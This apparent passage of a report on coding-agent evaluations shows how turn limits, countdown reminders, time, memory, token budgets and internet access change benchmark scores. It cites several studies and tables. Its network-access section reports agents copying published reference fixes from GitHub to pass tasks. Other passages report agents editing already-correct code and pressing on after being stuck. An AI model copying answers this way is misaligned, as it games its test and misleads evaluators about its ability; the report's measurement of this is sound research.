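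Gemini 3.1 Pro has more to gain from better handling of runs that end without a submission, up to 30 points judging by its submission rate alone. But on five tasks it never submitted in any run. On at least one of them, it spent all 250 turns repeating the same search and read commands and never edited a file, so there would be no changes to grade at the turn limit. A simple check for repeated sequences of three commands flagged all five tasks, so a harness could at least detect the loop and interrupt it.

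### Stopping too early and too late

An evaluator can prevent an agent from ending its run early. OpenAI did this in 2025 with one of the agents for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers. The drawback is that the agent will keep going even when it has nothing useful left to do.

Agents often keep working until they hit a limit, even when they are free to stop. Chen and colleagues took 102 repair tasks and sabotaged the environment, for example by making the source files read-only, so that only outside help could resolve the problem. They gave eight models 80 turns each. The models nearly always found evidence that they were stuck, after seven or eight turns on average, but then made another 39 tool calls. In 34.0% of the runs, they continued until a limit stopped them, although they could have ended the run at any time by reporting that they hadn't been able to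 check their work.

Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. The effect depended heavily on the model. The share fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while the two GPT-5.6 models had never hit the limit even without the tool. On tasks with no sabotage, every model's success rate changed by less than 4 percentage points.

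The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In one condition, the environment failed twice and then recovered. Agents handed the task over with an empty patch in ten runs where another attempt would have worked, and nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. That model's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A benchmark that only checks the final patch gives zero to both an agent that quit after two errors and one that used up all 80 turns, even though the two problems need opposite fixes.

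### When does a prompt reveal ability, and when does it help?

Evaluators who add a continuation prompt have to decide whether to credit the agent with the higher score. The case for doing so is strongest when a response hit the output cap, because the harness interrupted the model and "continue" lets it resume without giving it any information about the bug. A person using the agent would probably type the same thing.

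A reminder about the answer format is also fairly harmless, provided every agent gets it. If the grader needs a single number or a patch in a particular form, the harness has to tell the agent at some point. It would be better to do this at the start, because a later message also gives the agent another chance to work on the answer.

Prompting an agent to continue is harder to justify when it has chosen to stop without editing anything, because the prompt hints that the code still needs a change. The hint is always true on SWE-bench, where every task contains a real bug, but a real user's bug report may be out of date. Mehta tested four models on ten tasks where the correct fix was already in place. The right response was to leave the code alone, but each model edited it in 60 to 90% of runs. A prompt to continue would presumably raise that share. An ordinary benchmark would record only the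 benefit of such a prompt, because an empty patch never passes.

Much also depends on who would be present when the agent stops. A developer at the keyboard would tell GPT-5.6 Terra to try again after a temporary fault, but nobody would do so during an overnight job. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues measured the agent and its human helper together. They changed the harness of Qwen3-Coder-30B to show a reminder when the evidence showed the agent was stuck. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed it. A script repaired the environment after each accepted request, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. This is a fair measure of an agent that works with an operator, but it would overstate what the agent can do alone.

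In all these cases, the harness responds to something it can detect during the run, such as a cut-off response or an untouched repository. If a harness sent "continue" only when the patch had failed the hidden tests, the agent would learn from the message alone that its answer was wrong and get another attempt, help that no user without those tests could offer.

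## What do turn limits and countdown reminders do to scores?

A countdown reminder is a line of text that tells an agent how many turns remain before the harness ends the run. Unlike a continuation prompt, which arrives after the agent has stopped, it arrives while the agent can still finish. In one comparison with a limit of 44 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 60% of tasks with reminders and 24% without them. However, the researchers calculated the 24% from other runs, and much of the 36-point gap may come from the harness discarding unfinished work.

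### One experiment with three models

The comparison comes from *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026), which tested three 2025 models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The sample kept each repository's share of the full benchmark. The models ran in TRAE Agent, an open-source harness from ByteDance, where Gao and Peng both work. The agent has a file editor, a shell and a tool called `task_done`, and the harness saves the patch when the agent calls `task_done`.

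Each model first worked with no turn limit, and all 300 runs produced a patch. Gao and Peng then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's run lengths. The limits were 44, 52 and about 64 turns for Claude Sonnet 4; 19, 28.5 and 44.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro; and roughly 39, 50 and 66 for GPT-4.1. After every tool result, the harness added the line "ENVIRONMENT REMINDER: You have X turns left to complete the task."

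Another experiment allowed a one-time extension. The agent started with the lower limit, and if it ran out of turns before finishing, the harness granted enough extra turns to reach the next percentile. For Claude Sonnet 4, the initial limit was 44 turns and the extension was 8.

The table gives pass rates, with the number of empty patches in brackets:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
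|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% (0) | 63% (0) | 62% (0) |
| 25th percentile, reminders | 60% (16) | 26% (63) | 49% (26) |
| 50th percentile, reminders | 63% (11) | 52% (24) | 57% (10) |
| 75th percentile, reminders | 71% (3) | 65% (4) | 57% (3) |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64% (3) | 55% (12) | 57% (10) |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70% (1) | 64% (3) | 59% (1) |
| 25th percentile, no reminders (calculated) | 24% (73) | 20% (73) | 24% (71) |
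| 50th percentile, no reminders (calculated) | 46% (48) | 39% (49) | 40% (48) |
| 75th percentile, no reminders (calculated) | 63% (25) | 54% (25) | 54% (24) |

Gao and Peng report relative changes, which are easy to misread. Their 3.17% gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 75th percentile is a difference of two tasks, 65 instead of 63. Claude Sonnet 4's 20% loss at the tightest limit is a drop of 15 points.

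A difference of two tasks out of 100 could easily be chance, but Gao and Peng suggest that mild pressure made Gemini more focused. Their example is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With the limit, Gemini fixed it in 35 turns. Without one, it misread an error message, spent dozens of turns repairing its own faulty edits and failed after 82. They then ran the task ten times under each condition, and Gemini passed eight times with the limit and four times without it. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and they had picked the task because the first two runs came out differently.

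The turn counts show that each task got only one attempt, although the rules allow up to three when a run produces no patch. Extra attempts would have reduced the effect of a turn limit. Three attempts of 19 turns each would have taken about 3,600 turns for just the 63 tasks where Gemini produced no patch, but the whole condition took 1,749.

The limits saved money. At the 75th percentile, costs fell by 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for Gemini compared with the unlimited runs. Gemini took only 28% fewer turns, but the limits cut turns from its longest conversations, which cost the most to resend.

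With reminders, the limits affected scores mostly by changing how many patches the agents submitted. Of Claude Sonnet 4's non-empty patches, 71%, 71% and 73% passed at the three limits, from tightest to loosest. The figures were 70%, 68% and 68% for Gemini, and 66%, 63% and 59% for GPT-4.1. The patches submitted under a tight limit may have been for easier tasks, though, which would hide some loss of quality.

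### The score at a given limit

Suppose an agent doesn't know that a limit exists, and the harness discards unfinished work. Up to turn *T*, the agent behaves just as it would with no limit, so

score at limit *T* = (passing runs that end within *T* turns) / (all runs)

An evaluator can work this out for every *T* from a single set of unlimited runs. Gao and Peng obtained their figures for agents without reminders in this way, counting each run that went past the limit as an empty patch. Subtracting each row of their results from the next shows how many runs ended in each stretch of turns, and how many of those passed:

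| Length of the unlimited run | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 25th percentile | 24 of 27 passed | 20 of 27 | 24 of 29 |
| 25th to 50th | 22 of 25 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| 50th to 75th | 17 of 23 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Beyond the 75th | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The longest runs passed least often, presumably because hard tasks take longer. But a third to a half of those runs still passed, and a turn limit at the 75th percentile eliminates those passes.

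A turn limit affects the score only if some runs would have succeeded after it. Lowering Claude Sonnet 4's limit from 52 turns to 44 reduces its score by 22 points, because many of its successful runs end in that range. Adding a 64-turn limit where there was none reduces it by only 12 points.

The same rule explains how a limit can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro works in fewer turns than Claude Sonnet 4, so a limit of about 44 turns is the 75th percentile of its run lengths but only the 25th percentile of Claude's:

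| | About 44 turns, no reminders | About 44 turns, reminders | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 60% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 65% | 63% |

With no turn limit, Claude leads by 12 points. With a 44-turn limit and no reminders, it trails by 30, far more than chance could explain. With the same limit and reminders, it trails by 5, which could easily be chance on 100 tasks, so the two models may be about equal. A leaderboard that used the 44-turn limit would therefore have hidden or reversed Claude's lead, depending on whether the harness included a one-line reminder.

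Setting each model's limit at the same percentile avoids this, but it gives the models different numbers of turns. Gao and Peng describe Gemini's fall to 26% at the 25th percentile as a collapse under extreme pressure. But that limit gave Gemini 19 turns and Claude 44, and 19 may be too few to find, fix and test most of these bugs.

### Does the reminder improve the work or rescue it?

The calculated 24% is a reasonable estimate for a harness that doesn't show the model the turn limit and discards unfinished work. But 73 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 unlimited runs were still going at turn 44, and the calculation counts them all as failures. Some may already have had the right fix in the files and needed only a last round of tests. Grading at the limit would have credited those runs without any reminder, so the 36-point difference doesn't show that reminders made the model that much better at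 fixing bugs.

To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run agents with and without reminders and score both groups under both rules for unfinished work. For Claude Sonnet 4 at 44 turns, the available numbers fill half of the table:

| | Unfinished work discarded | Unfinished work graded |
|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 24% (calculated) | unknown, between 24% and about 75% |
| Reminders | 60% (measured) | unknown, between 60% and 76% |

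With reminders, 16 runs ended in an empty patch, so grading under this rule could add at most 16 passes. Without reminders, the score would be about 75% if every run that eventually passed already had its fix in place at turn 44, and 24% if none did. The reminder could therefore raise the score by 50 points, make no difference, or lower it, depending on the true values.

The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could score the same runs under both rules, since the harness only has to save the repository at turn 44 and record whether the agent has submitted. The condition without reminders may not need any new runs. If the logs of the unlimited runs are complete, they could replay each agent's commands up to turn 44 and test the resulting code without calling a model again.

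One of Gao and Peng's case studies shows why the effect of turn limits and reminders on scores is hard to predict. The task, django-15161, requires small changes to a series of classes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had just changed all of them when its first 52 turns ran out, and it used a 12-turn extension for the final tests. It would probably have passed if its work had been graded at turn 52. In another run, it had 64 turns from the start and spent more than 30 of them writing and debugging a test script for 15 classes at once. It never produced a patch, even though it received a reminder on every turn, so grading its work at the limit couldn't have helped much.

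There is some evidence that reminders made Claude work faster without making it much worse. Claude submitted within 44 turns in 84 runs with reminders, compared with 27 in the unlimited condition. If 27 of the 84 would have finished in time without reminders, the other 57 included 36 passes, or 63%. The 73 unlimited runs that took longer than 44 turns passed 70% of the time. This is a rough comparison between separate sets of runs, but it suggests Claude had been spending many of its later turns checking work that was already right.

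Reminders may also get agents to start writing. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), the harness allows 120 commands and scores whatever file the agent has left in the required place, even if the agent hits the limit. The researchers still added a running count of the commands used because, they say, agents without one tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. They don't report a measured effect.

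### Extensions and the number on the countdown

The pass rates don't support Gao and Peng's claim that their extension strategy is clearly superior to a fixed limit. In six comparisons with a fixed limit of the same maximum length, the extension solved 1, 2 and 3 more tasks in three, the same number in one, and 1 fewer in each of the other two. Differences of that size between single runs on 100 tasks can't show which strategy solves more.

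The savings look more solid. The extension cut the cost in all six comparisons, by 6 to 24%, and the number of turns by 8 to 15%. Gao and Peng attribute this to a fixed limit wasting turns on easy tasks, but a fixed limit doesn't force an agent to use all its turns. An agent with 52 turns can stop after 30 just as well as an agent with 44 turns and a possible 8 more. The two conditions have the same maximum, but they differ in the number on the countdown and in the message that grants more turns if that number reaches zero.

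This comparison tests how reminders affect behaviour better than the one with the calculated scores, because both sides are real runs with the same maximum. Agents that saw a smaller number finished sooner and solved about as many tasks. They also left fewer empty patches in five of the six comparisons and the same number in the sixth. At the 52-turn maximum, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 11 empty patches to 3, but its score rose by only one task. Either most of the patches it submitted in place of empty ones must have been wrong, or it failed other tasks by chance that it had solved in the other run.

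*SWE-Duel* (2026), in which coding agents plant bugs for other agents to fix, uses a stricter kind of extension. Agents get 50 turns per session and, if required files are still missing, up to three extensions of six turns each. The harness can check for missing files, so an agent that has delivered them gets no extra turns to polish them. The same limits apply in mini-SWE-agent, Codex and Claude Code, although, according to the benchmark's description, equal numbers of turns don't mean equal amounts of computing.

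### Limits on newer models

Most of the turn limits Gao and Peng used fell within the range of turns where their models were solving tasks. Whether a limit falls within that range today depends on the model, the task and even the instructions.

Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, ran one model at four turn limits. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. In the first, the model got no guidance about the repository. In the second, it got a short file with a summary of the code's structure and some general advice. In the third, it got a version of this file that the researchers had refined by having the model attempt invented bugs and revising the advice where it fell short.

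| Guidance | 25 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| General file | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Refined file | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

The scores at 200 turns are averages of four runs, and the others come from single runs. Without guidance, the score hardly depends on the limit. The agent used 2.3 times as many tokens at 200 turns as at 25, with no detectable gain in score. It wrote most of its patches in the first 25 turns and only 4.0% after turn 100, so raising the limit from 100 to 200 could hardly help. With the refined file, 12.6% of the patches came after turn 100.

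The limit also changes which file scores higher. At 50 turns, the general file led by 6.4 points (p = 0.022), but at 200 turns the refined file led by 4.7 points and was ahead in all four runs. Shepard and Albrecht think this is because an agent following the refined file has to reproduce the bug and trace its cause before editing, and 50 turns are often too few to do all of that. This is plausible, though the low score at 50 turns comes from a single run.

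When an agent runs out of turns without a patch, their harness calls the model once more and asks for a patch based on what the agent has seen so far. At 25 turns, between 44% and 68% of tasks ended this way, depending on the guidance. In the runs with 200 turns, only 5 of the 96 last-minute patches that the grader could evaluate passed, compared with 60% of the patches that agents produced normally. One likely reason for the low pass rate is that the harness allowed only 512 tokens for the last-minute patches.

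Among 43 tasks that the agent without guidance solved with 50 turns but failed with 100, there were only two in which it wrote a correct patch and then spoiled it. The most common explanation for the different results, in 18 cases, was that the two runs explored different paths.

Evaluators of the strongest models now tend to set limits that few runs reach. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris et al., 2026) tested 11 models in mini-SWE-agent on 53 tasks from SGLang, a program for serving language models. Agents had up to 350 turns and 210 minutes, and the harness graded their patches even if they hit a limit. Of 1,749 attempts, 27 failed after reaching the turn limit, and another 15 failed at the time limit. A higher turn limit could therefore have raised the average score by at most 1.5 points.

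The effect on a single model could be larger than that average. Each model made 159 attempts, so if all 27 failures came from one model, its score could be up to 17 points too low. The average number of turns per attempt ranged from 63 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 184 for Laguna S 2.1. Claude Opus 5 averaged 134 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for first place at 75%. With a limit of 100 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have won clearly, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4 with a limit of 44.

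*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 open-weight models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, but with different rules. It limited runs to 250 turns and counted any run longer than two hours as a failure. The Qwen models needed substantially more turns than GLM-4.7-Flash before they stopped, so a tighter turn limit would have lowered their scores more.

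Training can change how many turns a model needs. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model trained on example solutions tended to submit fairly early. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and gets rewards for success, it tested and edited more, and its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns. A limit of 100 turns might have had little effect on the earlier version but cut off many of the later version's runs, making the training look less effective than it was.

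For a small model, raising the turn limit can stop helping sooner. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that raising the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model quickly reduced the share of runs cut off, but made little further difference beyond about 140 turns. In the longest runs, the model was usually stuck retrying things that didn't work.

Models can benefit from higher turn limits on harder tasks, at least if they are able to solve them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tests four models on 423 programming tasks that require a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Scores showed little sign of levelling off at ten model calls, so the paper raised the limit to 50. The strongest model reached 87.1% on a group of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, while the three weaker ones made little or no further progress on them. The lower limit had hidden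 part of the strongest model's advantage on those tasks.

The wording of a task also affects the number of turns. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks with descriptions of varying detail. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the number of turns in successful runs by 16% but had no clear effect on the pass rate. Under a turn limit that cut off the longer runs, the shorter description would have lowered the score, and the model would have seemed unable to cope with vague instructions.

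### Reminders in current harnesses

Several harnesses from 2026 include reminders, but the designs differ. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs from scratch, warns them only when fewer than 20 turns or 10 minutes remain. It then sends the agent a message to wrap up and make sure that its solution compiles. This also reminds the agent of a requirement, since a program that doesn't compile would fail its tests however good the rest is.

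The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the remaining budget after every 10% used and sends the instruction "FINISH NOW" at 90%. If the agent still doesn't finish a text problem, the system submits the latest answer it has. Comparing this setup with a plain one wouldn't show how much of any gain came from the messages and how much from the automatic submission. The same problem applies to Gao and Peng's 36 points.

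A late warning and a countdown on every turn probably have different effects. An agent warned 20 turns before the end can still write down a fix it has already worked out, but it can't get back the 200 turns it spent exploring. A countdown from the start lets it plan, but this only helps if the model uses the number. In 63 of 100 runs with a 19-turn limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't submit even though it saw the countdown on every turn.

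Newer models may respond better to countdowns, because researchers have begun to train for this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that are told after each step how many tokens it used and how many are left. Before the next step, they must state how many tokens it will take. A model trained this way might gain more from a countdown than the 2025 models did, or it might cut its work short whenever it sees one.

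Gao and Peng's results hint at such a drawback. With reminders and a limit of 66 turns, GPT-4.1 passed 57 tasks, five fewer than with no limit. Only three of its runs ended without a patch, so at least two of the five lost passes must come from patches it submitted. That is too few to rule out chance, but an agent that is shown a countdown could well skip a test it would otherwise have run. In a benchmark like SWE-Serve, a countdown could rescue at most the 1.5% of attempts that failed at the turn limit, but the agent would see it in every other attempt too and might hurry unnecessarily.

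## How do time, token, machine and network settings change scores?

A turn limit allows the same number of model calls on any computer, but a time limit doesn't. In a five-minute run, a model that writes 50 tokens a second could write at most 15,000 tokens, even if commands took no time. If a provider served the same model twice as fast, the maximum would be 30,000. A slow test suite would leave less time for writing at either speed. A score under a time limit therefore also depends on the provider's speed, the machine and the length of the model's reasoning.

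The harness can also affect speed. When Liu and Han ran Qwen models on their own servers, each turn took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, because its requests did not efficiently reuse text that the server had already processed. They therefore gave Claude Code twice as much time. With equal time, it would have had roughly half as many turns, and its score would have partly measured a mismatch between the harness and the server software.

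### Time limits

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to earn first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. At the time, most tasks had a five-minute limit, but the company set the limit to 30 minutes for every task. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, left two unchanged and lowered three. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares the change to giving a student more time in an exam.

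The maintainers believed the company had acted in good faith. They replaced the score with a footnote, clarified the rules and wrote a checklist for approving submissions. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 was back in first place a day after the announcement, so the extra time hadn't decided the ranking. The maintainers published neither score in their announcement, so the case doesn't show how many points the extra time added.

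The effect of a time limit depends heavily on what the harness does with unfinished work. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran coding agents on 80 tasks, most of them from private repositories, and cancelled any run that reached 20 minutes. The grader then tested whatever patch existed. Of 81 cancelled runs, 22 already had a patch that passed.

| Harness and model | Median time of completed runs | Cancelled runs | Cancelled runs that passed |
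|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, Claude Opus 4.8 | 392 s | 1 of 160 | 0 |
| deepagents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 596 s | 32 of 160 | 11 |
| Codex SDK, GPT-5.5 | 280 s | 0 of 160 | none |
| deepagents, GPT-5.5 | 420 s | 7 of 160 | 4 |
| deepagents, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 650 s | 12 of 80 | 2 |
| deepagents, DeepSeek V3.2 | 943 s | 29 of 80 | 5 |

Deepagents is a harness that works with models from different companies, while the two SDKs come from the models' own developers. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents made about twice as many tool calls per run as the Claude Agent SDK, so it reached the limit far more often.

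A planning document for the study specified that timeouts would count as failures. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored 43.1% in deepagents instead of 50.0%. Its score in the Claude Agent SDK would have stayed at 48.8%, so deepagents would have gone from leading by about one point to trailing by almost six, with the same patches. The first version of the paper described the cancelled runs as failures, and Arjmandi corrected this after checking the archive.

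*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks, gave each run 50 minutes and, if time ran out, graded the patch as it stood. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs and passed 65 of them. Discarding those patches would have cut its score from 94.9% to about 84.7%, below the published score of every other system in the comparison. More time could have raised its score by at most 2 percentage points, because only 13 of the runs that reached the limit failed.

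On the repaired benchmark, 83% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cancelled runs passed, compared with only 27% of Arjmandi's. The difference is probably because Gemini 3.8 Flash solves nearly every task on the repaired benchmark, so most of its unfinished patches are also correct. Evaluators therefore can't use the pass rate of cancelled runs on one benchmark to correct the scores on another.

Some runs reach a time limit because they are not making progress, and a longer limit does little for them. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, 12 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode reached a 96-minute limit over two rounds. When Liu and Han repeated both rounds with a ten-hour limit, no run timed out, but passes rose only from 31 to 32, out of 89 scored runs each time. This is too few runs to rule out a gain of several points, but it gives no sign that the 96-minute limit was preventing many successes.

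Harnesses may also limit the time for a single command. In Dan and colleagues' runs, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds. Agents could still run longer jobs in the background, but time spent waiting for those jobs counted toward the same 50 minutes.

Even a long time limit constrains some models more than others. Frontier models rarely reach the eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

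### Memory and processors

A run can also fail because its container runs out of memory. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in how strictly the systems enforced the same memory and processor specifications.

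Software that runs containers has one setting for the memory it reserves for a container (the guaranteed allocation) and another for the amount at which it kills the container (the hard limit). Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic had used that number for both settings. If the number is 2 gigabytes and a test suite needs 2.1 gigabytes for one second, the software kills the container and the run ends. The company that hosts containers for the official leaderboard lets them exceed their allocation temporarily.

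Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest level enforced the recommended amounts exactly, and the most generous had no cap. Scores at these two levels differed by 6 points (p < 0.01), as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

Only part of that gap came from crashes. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Preventing crashes can explain at most 1.6 of those points. The rest presumably came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

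One task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher, even if it is the same for every model.

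Anthropic considers both tight and loose limits legitimate. Tight limits reward economical solutions, while loose ones reward agents that make good use of a large machine. Problems arise when a score is published without specifying the limit. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. That threshold is based mostly on one benchmark and doesn't include variation between reruns.

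The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times at each of several memory levels, and five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. If two runs disagree on about 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's comparisons, the standard error with this many runs is about 0.8 points. The gain would then be about two standard errors, so it is probably real. *Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs in which the company AI21 also found that container allocations affected pass rates.

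A benchmark's recommended resources can also be too small. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised version 2.0, it found that eight of the 89 tasks didn't provide enough resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. The revision fixed these and 20 other faulty tasks, and most of the agents tested scored higher afterwards. Because the revision included several kinds of repair, the increase doesn't measure the effect of resources alone.

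More processors can lower a score if the grader starts too many worker processes. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran some Python tests with an automatic setting for the number of workers. It started up to 128 for small test files, then crashed and reported that no tests had run. On 253 tasks, the grader also ran the entire repository's tests, which caused timeouts and memory failures. Either problem could make an agent with a correct patch fail. Dan and colleagues capped the number of workers at four and stopped the grader from running the entire repository's tests on those tasks.

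A full disk can cause the same kind of error, as it did 85 times in Arjmandi's first full round of grading. Arjmandi cleared the disk and regraded 114 suspect runs, after which no errors remained. The study had about 800 runs, so counting those 85 errors as failures would have badly distorted the results.

Infrastructure problems also led OpenAI to test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI. A model that passes 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it would pass.

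### Token budgets

A token budget limits the text a model reads and writes, so a slow server doesn't use it up any faster. But a score still applies only to the budget the evaluator used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six models on five benchmarks with unusually large budgets.

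They plotted the score against the number of tokens used, with the same calculation as for turn limits. On tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the curve's height at a given token budget is the share of all runs that reached a correct answer within it.

A score at a single budget doesn't show whether the model would keep improving with more. It can also put two models in the wrong order for someone who plans to use a different budget, as the 44-turn limit did with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving, so a small fixed budget would have hidden part of the progress from older to newer models.

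The gain from a larger budget varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

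The two coding benchmarks gained little, but their starting limits were already high. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at 473,000 to 16 million tokens. The table shows the gain from a starting point of 16 million tokens, so a test that stops at 473,000 could miss much more than 0.3 points. To make these estimates, they counted the tokens their own agents had used when the published turn or time limit would have stopped them. A harness that sends more text on each turn would give different numbers.

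All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, by the researchers' definition. They counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the token budget at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling. A model can therefore meet this definition even when doubling the budget again would barely change its score.

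More tokens also don't help an agent whose run ends when it submits. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 times and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. In one condition, the harness only confirmed that it had saved each answer and prompted the agent to improve it or try something else. Between the first submission and the best result, scores rose by 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench. When the harness also told agents whether each answer was correct, the gains were 16.0 and 12.4 points.

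Letting agents continue after their first submission therefore raised scores on these benchmarks far more than extending the usual token budget did. Scoring agents on the best of many submissions is generous, since a user may not know which one to keep. This matters less on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to stay with a correct answer once they had found it.

Readers often can't tell which token, time or turn limits applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and model announcements. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

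A rising curve doesn't prove that agents need more tokens, though. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, whatever the harness. It then worried that Claude Code and Codex might need more.

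To check, METR drew similar curves. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code showed no clear plateau, so METR repeated the measurement with a budget of 32 million tokens, four times the original. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

One possible explanation is that the harness told the agents how many tokens remained. An agent that sees its budget may keep working until little is left and then submit, which would make the curve rise near the end whatever the budget is. METR would therefore have to run the agent again with more tokens to settle the question.

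### Network access

Most SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so an agent with internet access can usually look up the real fix on GitHub, the website where developers share code. In early runs that Liu and Han later discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. In 152 of these, the agent's request included the number of the task's bug report or of the proposed fix. Claude models did the same in only 4 of 445 attempts.

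Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If the 312 attempts that fetched the fix would otherwise have passed 71% of the time, internet access raised the overall pass rate by about 18 points. This estimate is rough, and the true effect would be larger if agents searched more often on tasks they found hard, as they may have. The Claude models would have gained almost nothing, so models that looked up the answer would have had an advantage over them in a comparison.

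The number of fixes that agents copy usually overstates how much copying raises their scores, because they could have solved many of those tasks without help. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, though a few might have failed in an ordinary rerun too.

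Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, but it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55 points of that score. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed later versions of the code from the repository's history, the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so its gap behind Opus grew from 12 points to 19.

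Rerun noise can't explain losses this large. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

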